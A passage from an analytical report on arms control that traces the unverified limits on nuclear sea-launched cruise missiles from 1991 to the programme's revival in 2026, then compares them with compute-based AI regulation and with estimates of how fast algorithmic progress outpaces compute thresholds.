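American officials later questioned whether Russia had kept all its 1991 and 1992 promises on tactical weapons. Moscow maintained that it had, and the two governments had no agreed way to settle the matter. NTI notes that the initiatives' lack of verification makes it hard to tell whether each country has complied, whether it could reverse the withdrawals, and whether it intends to keep to them.

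The promises also differed in how easily a government could break them. The Soviet Union had promised to eliminate some kinds of warhead, and it could break that promise by leaving them in storage. The promise for existing nuclear SLCMs was only to remove them from ships and submarines. Storing them on land was consistent with everything Bush and Gorbachev had said, so uncertainty about Russian stores would not have shown that Moscow had returned the missiles to sea.

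The Russian expert Belous accepted that the withdrawals were an essential step towards removing the danger of a sudden attack, but he called them only a partial solution because conventional cruise missiles remained on the ships. He worried that the United States might secretly fit these with nuclear warheads, and he claimed that the Livermore laboratory was developing interchangeable warheads for a number of weapons. OTA had found that converting a Tomahawk required major work at a factory, so his fear would have been realistic only with a new design. Belous also thought that 50 to 60 nuclear SLCMs from three or four submarines could destroy an enemy's bombers on their airfields and its missile submarines in port, and disrupt its command system. OTA and Lewis and Postol had considered much the same attack in 1992.

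His remedies were close to those that Valerie Thomas had compared twenty years earlier, from an exchange of figures to inspections at factories, in ports and on ships. He noted that the withdrawals had simplified inspections of ships and submarines, which were now supposed to carry only conventional cruise missiles. Inspectors would only need to confirm that there were no nuclear missiles on board, rather than count them. The detectors on the *Slava* had shown that this was possible at short range, at least for an unshielded warhead.

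### The declarations expire

Belous published his proposals in November 2009, while the two governments were negotiating a replacement for START. The treaty expired that December. The SLCM declarations were to remain in force only as long as the treaty did, so the ceiling of 880 lapsed with it, along with the obligation to report each year on long-range nuclear SLCMs, the lists of ships and the ban on missiles with more than one nuclear weapon. The promises of 1991 and 1992 had no expiry date.

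## Nuclear cruise missiles return to naval plans, 2010–2026

On 8 April 2010, four months after START expired, Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START. Like START, it left out sea-launched cruise missiles (SLCMs), but this time the two governments did not exchange declarations about them, so only the unverified promises of 1991 and 1992 still kept the missiles off ships.

Two days before the signing, the Obama administration published its Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of American nuclear policy, which recommended retiring TLAM-N. The review called the missile redundant because the United States had several other nuclear weapons it could send to support its allies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear-Armed Sea-Launched Cruise Missile (SLCM-N)* (2025), the navy had kept the option of returning the stored missiles to attack submarines, which some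 observers saw as proof of American commitment to allies in Asia. The navy finished retiring the missile in 2013. The United States therefore eliminated its whole stock in the first four years without any declaration, although the declarations had never required it to do so.

### Kalibr and the 9M729

In October 2015, Russian warships in the Caspian Sea fired Kalibr cruise missiles at targets in Syria, about 1,500 kilometres away. The Kalibr family includes anti-ship, anti-submarine and land-attack versions. Some of the ships displaced less than 1,000 tonnes and were far smaller than any vessel that carried a long-range SLCM in 1991.

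The missiles fired at Syria had conventional warheads. That December, after a submarine had also fired Kalibrs at Syria, Vladimir Putin said the missile could carry either conventional or nuclear warheads. His remark is the best-known evidence for a nuclear version, and American analysts generally treat the missile as nuclear-capable. But the remark does not establish that Russia has built the nuclear warheads or sent them to sea.

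If Russia has developed a nuclear version of the Kalibr, it has broken Boris Yeltsin's promise of January 1992 to develop no new types of nuclear SLCM. Outsiders have no agreed way to find out. In the 1990s, an American analyst would have been suspicious on seeing an SS-N-21 loaded onto a submarine, but would learn almost nothing from seeing a Kalibr loaded today. Russia now benefits from the ambiguity that the Tomahawk long gave the United States.

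The other disputed missile, the 9M729, was launched from land, where the INF Treaty's ban on cruise missiles started at a range of 500 kilometres. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty, and it later named the missile. In November 2018 Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, said Russia had flown the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. The treaty let countries test missiles meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land, so each kind of test could pass as legal, even though together they produced a banned weapon. If Coats was right, the freedom to build long-range missiles for ships had helped Russia hide the development of a land-based one.

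Russia denied the charge. In January 2019 it displayed the missile's canister and gave the range as 480 kilometres. Both sides agreed that the missile existed but disputed its range, so a single photograph could not prove a violation of the INF ban. NATO governments accepted the American account, though the United States kept much of its evidence secret. Donald Trump had announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the INF Treaty, and the withdrawal took effect on 2 August 2019.

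### SLCM-N, from proposal to mandate

By then the first Trump administration had proposed a new nuclear missile for the navy. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, it called for two "modest supplements" to American forces, both meant to provide lower-yield options for a regional war. One was the W76-2, a low-yield warhead for the existing Trident submarine-launched ballistic missile. The Pentagon announced the warhead's deployment in 2020. The other was SLCM-N, which would take longer.

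The review presented SLCM-N partly as a way to answer the 9M729 without breaking the INF Treaty. It also suggested that the missile might give Moscow a reason to negotiate over its shorter-range nuclear weapons. In 1972, Melvin Laird had hoped the first American SLCM would have a similar effect.

Joe Biden's administration asked for a little money for SLCM-N in its first budget and then tried to cancel it. In its 2022 review, the administration argued that the W76-2 had made SLCM-N unnecessary and doubted that the new missile alone would give the United States much leverage in talks. Russia has refused to negotiate about its shorter-range nuclear weapons, which it says it needs to offset NATO's conventional superiority. The navy called SLCM-N "cost prohibitive" and expected it to arrive too late. Cancelling it would have saved $2.1 billion over five years.

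Congress kept the missile program going. The table combines figures from the Congressional Research Service, the Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act (S. 4784)* (2026). It leaves out the warhead, which has its own budget.

| Fiscal year | Regular request for the missile | What Congress did |
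|---|---|---|
| 2023 | None | Appropriated $25 million |
| 2024 | None | Appropriated $130 million |
| 2025 | None | Authorised $252 million |
| 2026 | None | Authorised $210 million, on top of $2 billion in a separate budget law of July 2025 |
| 2027 | None | A Senate committee proposed $250 million |

The earlier blanks reflected the wish of Biden's officials to end the programme. Those for 2026 and 2027 do not reflect opposition, since the second Trump administration supports the programme and has been spending the $2 billion.

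Congress also made the proposal a legal requirement. The defence act for fiscal 2024 required the Pentagon to set up a formal programme and have the missile in service by 30 September 2034. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's comparison of the bills for 2026, the Senate wanted to bring that date forward to 2032, while the House wanted to remove the programme's status as a major acquisition. The final act kept the 2034 date but required a limited number of missiles by 30 September 2032. It left the Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body of the Pentagon and the agency that builds the warheads, to set that number.

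### The programme in late 2026

Vice Admiral Johnny Wolfe, who then ran the navy's nuclear missile programmes, told Congress in April 2026 that both dates were achievable. Wolfe (2026), in *FY 2027 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities*, reported that the programme had passed its first formal milestone in December 2025, four months early. On 23 September 2026 the navy signed five prototype agreements worth $743.6 million, according to The Vanguard USA's *SLCM-N nuclear cruise missile gets $743.6M for prototypes*. Dynetics, Raytheon and Northrop Grumman are developing rival missiles, and two other companies are designing canisters. The work should finish by the end of 2027.

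Funding is the more obvious threat to the schedule. In May Senator Deb Fischer warned the acting navy secretary that leaving the missile out of the 2027 request could make the navy miss its deadline, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Fischer criticizes lack of SLCM-N funding, discourages reconciliation process* (2026). Brandon Williams, whose agency builds the warhead, had said in April that the warhead was ahead of schedule and that he expected to seek more funds for 2028. The navy expects to request another $6.1 billion for research and development by 2031, according to the Arms Control Association's *Costs Soar in $1.45 Trillion Defense Request*. In 2023 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the missile and warhead would cost $10 billion up to 2032, excluding later production and the cost of fitting the missile to submarines, storing it and operating it.

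The planned carrier is the Virginia-class attack submarine, whose vertical tubes also hold conventional Tomahawks, so it would again be difficult to tell which kind of missile lay under a closed hatch. SLCM-N could still be easier to count than TLAM-N in one respect. Wolfe said that the navy would store and load it at its Strategic Weapons Facilities at Kings Bay, Georgia, and Bangor, Washington, which already handle Trident missiles. American nuclear weapons for attack submarines would then pass through two well-guarded sites, which would come close to providing the choke point that OTA could not find for the Tomahawk. The most intensive scheme that Valerie Thomas considered in 1989 would have covered 16 sites. However, the two-site plan is an American arrangement that a later government could change, and it would not help Washington count Russian missiles.

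Raytheon plans to assemble its version from "mature, modular building blocks", according to Naval Today's *US Navy picks Raytheon to advance development of submarine-launched missile* (2026). The modular design should speed up development, but it might also make a conventional version easier to build. Inspectors would then face the same problem of telling nuclear missiles from conventional ones that look alike. Nothing public indicates that the navy wants a conventional version. The nuclear warhead will come from the W80 family, which will also arm the air force's next air-launched cruise missile. OTA had worried about this kind of shared supply.

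### Nuclear missiles on surface ships again?

The withdrawals of 1991 ended the nuclear role of American surface ships, and the navy has now proposed to restore it. In December 2025 the administration announced a class of guided-missile battleships named after Trump, which the navy has said would carry SLCM-N. The design has 128 vertical launch cells, hypersonic missiles, lasers and an electromagnetic gun, according to OKDiario's *23.400 millones de dólares por barco*. The navy wants 15 of the ships. Barrett (2026) reported in *Trump-class battleship program will cost $275 billion, CBO report says* that the CBO expects them to cost $275 billion, including $23.4 billion for the first.

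The battleships may never go to sea. Outlook India's *Trump-Class Battleships* reports that the lead ship is not due in service until 2036 and that senators proposed cutting the entire $1 billion the navy had requested for advance purchases. The House Armed Services Committee drafted a section that would forbid a construction contract until the navy certifies that the ship's technology is ready. *Did The Blue Wave Just Sink Trump's Battleship?* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reports that opposition had been growing in both parties even before the Democrats' victories in the November 2026 elections. For now, the battleship plan lacks the legal deadline and billions of dollars that support the submarine plan.

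### The case for and against the missile

Supporters base their case on a gap they see between American and Russian forces. Wolfe told Congress that America's adversaries had nuclear weapons for regional wars and that the United States had few ways to respond in kind. A submarine could keep such weapons near a conflict without an ally's permission to base them there. This is probably the supporters' best argument in Asia, where the United States bases no nuclear weapons on land. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment accepts several of their claims about performance. According to UA.News' *US Navy signs agreement with Raytheon to develop nuclear missile*, he thinks SLCM-N could deploy covertly, arrive sooner than air-dropped nuclear bombs and perhaps get through defences more reliably.

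Aircraft can already deliver low-yield weapons, but crews have to load and fuel the aircraft in view of satellites, and regional airfields are vulnerable. General Anthony Cotton, the commander of American nuclear forces, wrote in 2023 that he wanted a low-yield weapon that could respond "without visible generation", meaning without such preparations. A missile that a navy can move forward unseen in a crisis is useful to a president, but much the same concealment prevents other governments from counting it, which makes arms control harder.

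Most opponents have been officials responsible for paying for the missile or finding room for it. Lloyd Austin, Biden's Secretary of Defense, testified in 2022 that the missile's cost far outweighed the "marginal capability" it would add. The Biden administration said the W76-2, air-launched cruise missiles and bombs on F-35 fighters were sufficient for limited nuclear attacks. It also argued in 2023 that nuclear missiles would displace conventional ones and burden crews with extra training and maintenance. Carlos Del Toro, the navy secretary, raised similar concerns in 2024.

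The scholar Misato Matsuoka warns that in a crisis, another country might be unable to tell whether a submarine had launched a conventional or a nuclear missile, and might respond to one as if it were the other. The low-yield W76-2 warhead poses a similar problem, because a radar operator cannot tell it from the much more powerful warheads that Trident missiles usually carry. But the United States often fires conventional Tomahawks, so there would be many more chances to mistake one for a nuclear missile.

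The missile also revives the problem of port visits. For decades American attack submarines carried no nuclear weapons, so a host government could admit one without asking whether it had any aboard. Japan bars American ships carrying nuclear weapons from its ports, and UA.News reports that Japan is considering a formal exception for emergencies. Beijing has criticised the idea.

### New START runs out

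New START, which did not cover these missiles, was already failing. It limited each side to 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying he could not admit American inspectors while NATO governments sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine. He promised to keep to the numerical limits. Russia also stopped exchanging data, though both sides said they still observed the limits, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026).

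On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to keep New START's central limits for one year after the treaty expired, provided the United States did the same. In October Trump told reporters that this sounded like a good idea, but Washington never formally accepted. By February 2026 Trump was calling the treaty a "bad deal" and asking for a modernised one. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that meaningful arms control had to include China "because of their vast and rapidly growing stockpile" (Los Angeles Times, *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends*, 2026), but China had refused to join.

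New START expired on 5 February 2026. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, argued that extending it would not have helped the United States even if the law had allowed another extension. He objected that China faced no limits and that the treaty did not cover Russia's tactical nuclear weapons. Those weapons include naval missiles, and the United States had earlier kept its own SLCMs out of START.

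Axios reported that negotiators in Abu Dhabi that week had discussed whether to observe the limits informally for at least six months. Dmitry Peskov, Putin's spokesman, said that both sides saw the need to start arms talks soon, but that he found an informal extension hard to imagine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). The U.S. and Russian militaries agreed to restore the high-level contacts they had suspended in 2021.

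Little followed for months. In July Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy in Geneva, blamed the treaty's end on America's wish to use its "breakaway nuclear capability", according to *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He presumably meant the ability to put stored warheads back on missiles. In August a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that no dialogue was under way and that Moscow saw no point in further initiatives (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). Peskov said on 28 September that talks should have started "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026).

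Gatilov's complaint has some basis in American plans. The Senate committee's defence bill for 2027 would authorise two more types of nuclear weapon for regional wars, one launched from the surface and one from the air. The committee also asked for a briefing on progress in reopening missile tubes the navy had closed on Ohio-class submarines, now that New START no longer limits them.

On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen at the first summit of the three countries' leaders. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but their joint statement set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Trump had said that morning that China would stop its build-up only if the United States cut 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing".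 In his published remarks, Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the two larger powers make deep cuts first. This might indicate some flexibility, though Kang writes in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that China still holds to the demand.

### Putin's offer and the declarations of 1991

Like the SLCM declarations, Putin's offer would have had each side limit itself by a political promise. The table also covers the last three years of New START, when the treaty was formally in force but its verification had stopped.

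| | SLCM declarations, 1991 | New START, 2023–2026 | Putin's offer, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 880 missiles | 1,550 warheads; 700 missiles and bombers | The same as New START |
| Reciprocity | Identical promises | Both sides said they complied | Conditional on an American promise that never came |
| Data | Yearly plans for five years ahead, and lists of carriers | Exchanges stopped | None offered |
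| Checking | National means, such as satellites | The same | The same |

The limits differ most in how close they were to the actual forces. Keeping to the ceiling of 880 had required no sacrifice from either side, but New START's limits were close to what each side had deployed. Fox News cites estimates of about 1,700 deployed strategic warheads on each side, slightly above 1,550 because the treaty counts bombers leniently. Putin was therefore offering to make a real concession and asking Washington to do the same.

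A promise that sets real limits needs better checking, and this one would have had less data behind it than the declarations of 1991. Satellites could still have counted silos, submarines and bombers well enough to check the limit of 700, but they could not have checked the limit of 1,550 warheads. New START had replaced START's attributed numbers with a count of the warheads actually on the missiles, which a government could not confirm without looking inside them. The offer's short term reduced the danger, since a year is little time to load warheads onto a large part of a missile force. Both governments also still knew a good deal from earlier inspections, though they had no such record for SLCMs.

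The SLCM declarations also accompanied a verified treaty. If the American promise had proved false, START would still have limited most of the weapons that mattered. Putin's promise, by contrast, would have had to replace a treaty. That may help explain why Peskov rejected an informal arrangement in 2026, although Moscow had accepted one for SLCMs in 1990.

### Did the missing count cause the revival?

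The lack of an agreed limit on SLCMs mostly did not affect these decisions. The United States had no such limit in 2010, when it decided to scrap its SLCMs, or in 2018, when it decided to build new ones. American officials explained the second decision by pointing to Russian and Chinese forces, and none of them gave the lack of a limit as a reason. The old ceiling of 880 would not have stopped them either, because a new force as large as the old one would be well below it. Only a ban or a much lower limit would have blocked SLCM-N or a nuclear Kalibr.

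The gap did affect where the weapons went. In 2018 the INF Treaty still barred the United States from answering the 9M729 with a land-based missile, so the administration proposed a sea-based one, which no treaty banned. This is better evidence that a treaty pushed competition into an uncounted class than anything from 1987 or 1991. But it explains why the administration chose a naval missile better than it explains why the programme survived. The INF Treaty ended in 2019, yet Congress kept funding SLCM-N, and the Senate committee now wants a surface-launched nuclear weapon as well.

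Yearly declarations might still have been useful if the two governments had continued them. Under the 1991 terms, the United States would have to declare in 2027 how many missiles it planned to deploy in 2032. Russia would learn little from that figure, because the American timetable is already in public law. A Russian figure would be more informative, because Russia has published nothing comparable about a nuclear Kalibr. But if Russia declared zero, the United States would have no better way to check than it had in 1991.

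## Limits on computing power leave algorithmic progress uncounted, 2023–2026

Governments that want to limit artificial intelligence (AI) have to decide what to count, as the START negotiators did when they settled on launchers. There is no agreed way to measure how dangerous an AI model is, so most laws and proposals count the computing power used to make it.

Developers train a model such as the one behind ChatGPT by running huge amounts of text through specialised chips, which adjust the model's internal numbers, or parameters, until it predicts the text well. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). It has grown about fivefold a year for the most compute-intensive models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

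Computing power is suitable for a limit because it is physical, expensive and partly visible. Chips are made in factories, housed in buildings and run on electricity. SB 1047, a California bill from 2024 that never became law, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Spending on that scale produces invoices. A data centre large enough for such training is also hard to hide from satellites, but a picture of its roof does not show what the chips are computing, just as a closed hatch on a ship or submarine did not show which missile was under it.

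### The thresholds now in law

Under the EU's AI Act as it stood in July 2026, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP (European Commission, *Article 51*). The developer must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the model's risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity protections (European Commission, *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*). These duties have applied since August 2025. Regulators also use a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP to help decide which models count as general-purpose.

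California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations is ten times the EU's main one. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than that amount. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the count includes any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, further rounds of training that shape a model's behaviour. All these developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if a threat is imminent, according to the California State Assembly analysis of the bill.

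Most of SB 53's duties apply only to developers with annual revenues above $500 million, as Latham & Watkins' *California assumes role as lead US regulator of AI* points out. These companies must publish a safety framework and assess catastrophic risks. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* notes that violations can bring civil penalties.

Neither law limits how much compute anyone may use. A developer that crosses a threshold takes on duties and can contest the EU's presumption, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Caps on compute exist only in proposals. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers schemes in which governments would monitor large clusters of chips and apply a threshold to the training done on them.

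Both laws provide for reviewing their thresholds, which may become outdated. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend its thresholds when necessary to reflect "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency", and the Commission says the 10²⁵ figure is under review. In California, the Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and may recommend changes, according to the National Law Review.

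### A better way to spend the same compute

A developer with a fixed compute budget has to decide how large to make a model and how much text to train it on. As a rule of thumb, the budget is

*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens, which are words or parts of words. A budget of 6 × 10²³ FLOP pays for 100 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. It also pays for half as many parameters and twice as many tokens.

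In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to put most of any increase in compute into larger models. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, and trained a model, Chinchilla, to show it. The earlier advice was wrong partly because it rested on experiments with small models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that at 2023 budgets the correction was equivalent to having 3.7 times as much compute. This assumes that developers had followed the old advice, and for many models it is unclear whether they had.

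The correction can be stated in one sentence and needed no new hardware, so an inspector would have counted the same number of chips before and after it.

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a developer needs each year to reach the same performance, so a rate of 3 means a third of the compute after one year. They multiply actual training compute by the accumulated gain to get "effective compute". Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses the term "software progress" instead, because much of the gain may come from better training data.

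Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment that separated the effect of changes to the model from the effect of changes to the data. The model changes were those between GPT-2 in 2019 and the more recent OLMo-2. The data changed from about nine billion tokens of web pages linked on Reddit to carefully filtered text from the whole internet, and this accounted for most of the gain. The distinction makes little difference for arms control, since a filtered dataset is as easy to copy as a method and no easier to see.

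### How fast the methods improve

The usual estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper fitted a statistical model to more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text, to separate the effect of more compute from that of better methods. It found that the compute needed for a fixed score had halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months, which is roughly a threefold improvement each year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still uses the estimate, with a halving time of 8.4 months.

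The statistical model assumed every developer had equally good methods at any given date. In Epoch AI's review, one of its creators concedes that this is "clearly false" and notes that, according to a critic, Parker Whitfill, true growth might be as much as nine times slower.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a wider range of tests. Developers' models soon outgrow any single test, so the team combined 38 of them to place 179 models on one scale of capability. They then wrote

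capability = *k* ln(*F*) + *b*

where *F* is training compute, *k* is how much capability extra compute buys, and *b* is the quality of the methods. To estimate *k* they needed models that shared the same methods but differed in compute. Only three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, gave them enough data, and the average *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models of each period, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

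The result depends heavily on *k*. The first two Llama generations imply yearly factors of 5 and 4, and the third implies 20. Including statistical error, the range is from 1 (no progress) to 50.

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimated how quickly the compute needed to match a capability falls after a model first reaches it. For each of a series of scores on a common index, he identified the models that set successive records for reaching it with the least compute, and fitted a line to their compute over time. The required compute fell by a factor of 16 a year on the median line and by about 60 on a weighted average. After considering other evidence, he settled on an estimate of 20, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

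Two models from Alibaba illustrate the speed of algorithmic progress. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and was more capable, though it used about a tenth of the training compute.

A critic in the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that the estimates of yearly progress for individual scores ranged from 1.2× to more than 19,000×, which suggests an unreliable method. Newer models are also more likely to have been trained for the tests themselves. But Scher and his critic made fairly close forecasts of how much the compute needed for one particular score would fall in a year. Scher forecast about 20-fold, and the critic about 13-fold.

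Catching up is probably faster than advancing the frontier, because a follower knows that the goal is possible and can use the leader's model. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the original model's capabilities for 3 per cent of the compute. Scher's figures are therefore a better guide to how fast a capability spreads than to how fast the leader improves.

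Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 models in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* and found that methods shared across the industry improved 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's reviewer now guesses about 10-fold a year when all stages of training are counted, but says his guess could easily change.

| Source | Evidence | Yearly factor |
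|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | About 3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 38 benchmarks, three Llama families | About 6 (1 to 50) |
| MIRI | Cheapest model at each score, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60, for catching up |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated to 2023 | 2.1 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Comparison of 809 models, 2022–2025 | About 3.5, for shared methods |
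| Epoch AI | Judgement from the literature | About 10 (2 to 50) |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* examines three estimates of 3 to 4 times a year and argues that two describe the cost of training and one the cost of running a finished model. Their agreement can therefore mislead. The evidence supports "several times a year" for recent models but doesn't support a more exact figure.

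### Do the gains need more compute?

All but one of the figures in the table are based on the assumption that an improvement is worth the same factor on a small computing budget as on a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested that assumption on the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The transformer replaced the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. A transformer can compare each token directly with earlier ones.

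In experiments with small models, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extending the trend to the compute budgets of 2023 gave an early transformer a 352-fold advantage over the LSTM. The other changes tested, such as better optimisers, together gave less than a tenfold gain, which did not seem to depend on scale.

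By this estimate, methods improved 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, or by a factor of 2.1 a year. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88 per cent of that improvement on a logarithmic scale. Much of the apparently steady progress may have come from these two advances becoming more valuable as developers bought more chips. The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. A series of ever-larger modern transformers improves by 63 per cent a year when compared with LSTMs, but shows no improvement when compared with ordinary transformers.

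If this is right, a cap on compute would also slow algorithmic progress, because the gains from existing inventions would stop growing. But the experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, and the conclusions concern budgets many thousands of times larger. Epoch AI objects that capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by scale alone. Those improvements could have come from better data.

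Progress also varies between skills. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimated the best score models could reach with a given amount of compute for pre-training, the main first stage of training. On four of six benchmarks, the relationship between compute and best score in earlier models also held closely for later ones. In mathematical reasoning, the score attainable with the same compute kept rising. A single yearly rate of progress is therefore at best an average over very different skills.

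### Two rivals under the same cap

Suppose two rivals agree on a cap for the compute in any one training run, and both use all of it. If *C* is the cap, *g* the factor by which a rival's methods improve each year and *t* the number of years, then

effective compute = *C* × *g*ᵗ

The table shows the multiplier on the cap for a rival that improves threefold a year and one that improves sixfold.

| | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
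|---|---|---|---|
| *g* = 3 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| *g* = 6 | 6 | 36 | 216 |
| Gap between the rivals | 2 | 4 | 8 |

With a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, the slower rival's model after three years would match one trained with 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP using the original methods, and the faster rival's would match one trained with 2.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Without breaking the agreement, the faster rival would be as far ahead as if it had used eight times the permitted compute.

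Because capability rises with the logarithm of compute, an eightfold gap comes to only 0.35 points on the scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using that paper's average *k*. This is close to the difference between the GPT-4 of March 2023 and the Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024. The leading models were gaining 0.55 points a year, so at that pace the faster rival would be seven or eight months ahead. But under the cap, the slower rival can rely only on its own threefold improvement, and would need almost two more years to reach the same level.

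The example assumes that the rivals start level, improve at constant rates that do not depend on the cap, and learn nothing from each other. The rates of 3 and 6 are two measurements of the whole field, made with different methods. Nobody has shown that two real competitors improve at such different rates for years.

Real developers differ in how efficiently they use compute at any one time. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient as small developers, and that Microsoft, which made mostly smaller models, was about 60 times as efficient. Two models from the same company could differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 40. However, these are differences in level, so a rival that is twice as efficient today will not necessarily be four times as efficient next year.

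Leaks, publications and imitation would shrink the gap. If the slower rival can copy everything the faster one knew six months earlier, the gap settles at the square root of 6, or about 2.4, however long the agreement has been in force. With a delay of a year it settles at 6, and with three months at about 1.6.

Much of this copying already happens. DeepMind published the Chinchilla result, and researchers everywhere use the transformer. Epoch AI thinks that fast software progress, perhaps helped by distillation, explains how the Chinese developer DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1 model within months while using less training compute. But a government that saw its methods as a military advantage would have reason to classify them, and a developer can restrict access to its models. Scher mentions a report that Anthropic cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude. Distillation also has a limit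 under a cap, because it reduces the compute needed for an existing capability without showing how to exceed it.

### Adding and multiplying

The uncounted missiles added to the counted total, so a side with the 6,000 warheads START allowed and the full 880 SLCMs had 6,880 weapons. A better algorithm, which limits on computing power don't count, multiplies the output of every permitted chip. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the effect as if the owner had more hardware.

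Cuts in counted warheads make a fixed number of uncounted missiles matter more, but halving a compute cap halves the effective compute of both AI rivals, so the eightfold gap between them stays the same. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that some methods lose much of their value on small compute budgets, cuts could even narrow the gap.

In other respects, uncounted algorithmic progress is a harder problem than uncounted missiles. A navy had to pay for each additional nuclear Tomahawk, whereas a developer pays for a discovery once and can apply it on every chip it owns. The gains also compound. If methods improve threefold every year, a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to fall to 3.7 × 10²⁴ within three years to keep the effective compute it allows from rising.

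A fixed threshold becomes outdated in the same way. The catch-up rate is the relevant one here because the law is meant to cover anyone who can build a dangerous model. At Scher's 20-fold rate, a capability that first took 10²⁶ FLOP would drop below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ in about nine months. The Commission's guidelines partly address this for compressed models. According to Technology's Legal Edge, a smaller version of a large model still counts as general-purpose if the original did. That rule doesn't apply to a model trained with little compute from the start.

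*The Closing Window* reports that published estimates of algorithmic progress range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. It concludes that governments would have to keep lowering the threshold and that dangerous training would eventually fit on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. If a single consumer graphics chip were enough, limits on compute would probably become unworkable.

### Compute as an upper bound

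Chips still limit what good methods can do, much as launchers limited how many cruise missiles a fleet could carry. Mertens and colleagues found that differences in training compute explain 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier. Training compute rose nearly 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B, the best model of their first period, and GPT-4.5, the best of their last, an increase that alone could account for the whole improvement in score. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without superior access to compute.

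This is strong evidence about a race in which anyone may buy more chips, but weaker evidence about a race under a cap, because any difference between rivals with the same compute must come from methods and data. Even in the uncapped years, methods mattered a great deal below the frontier. The compute needed to reach one modest score fell 50-fold among the major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when smaller developers are included.

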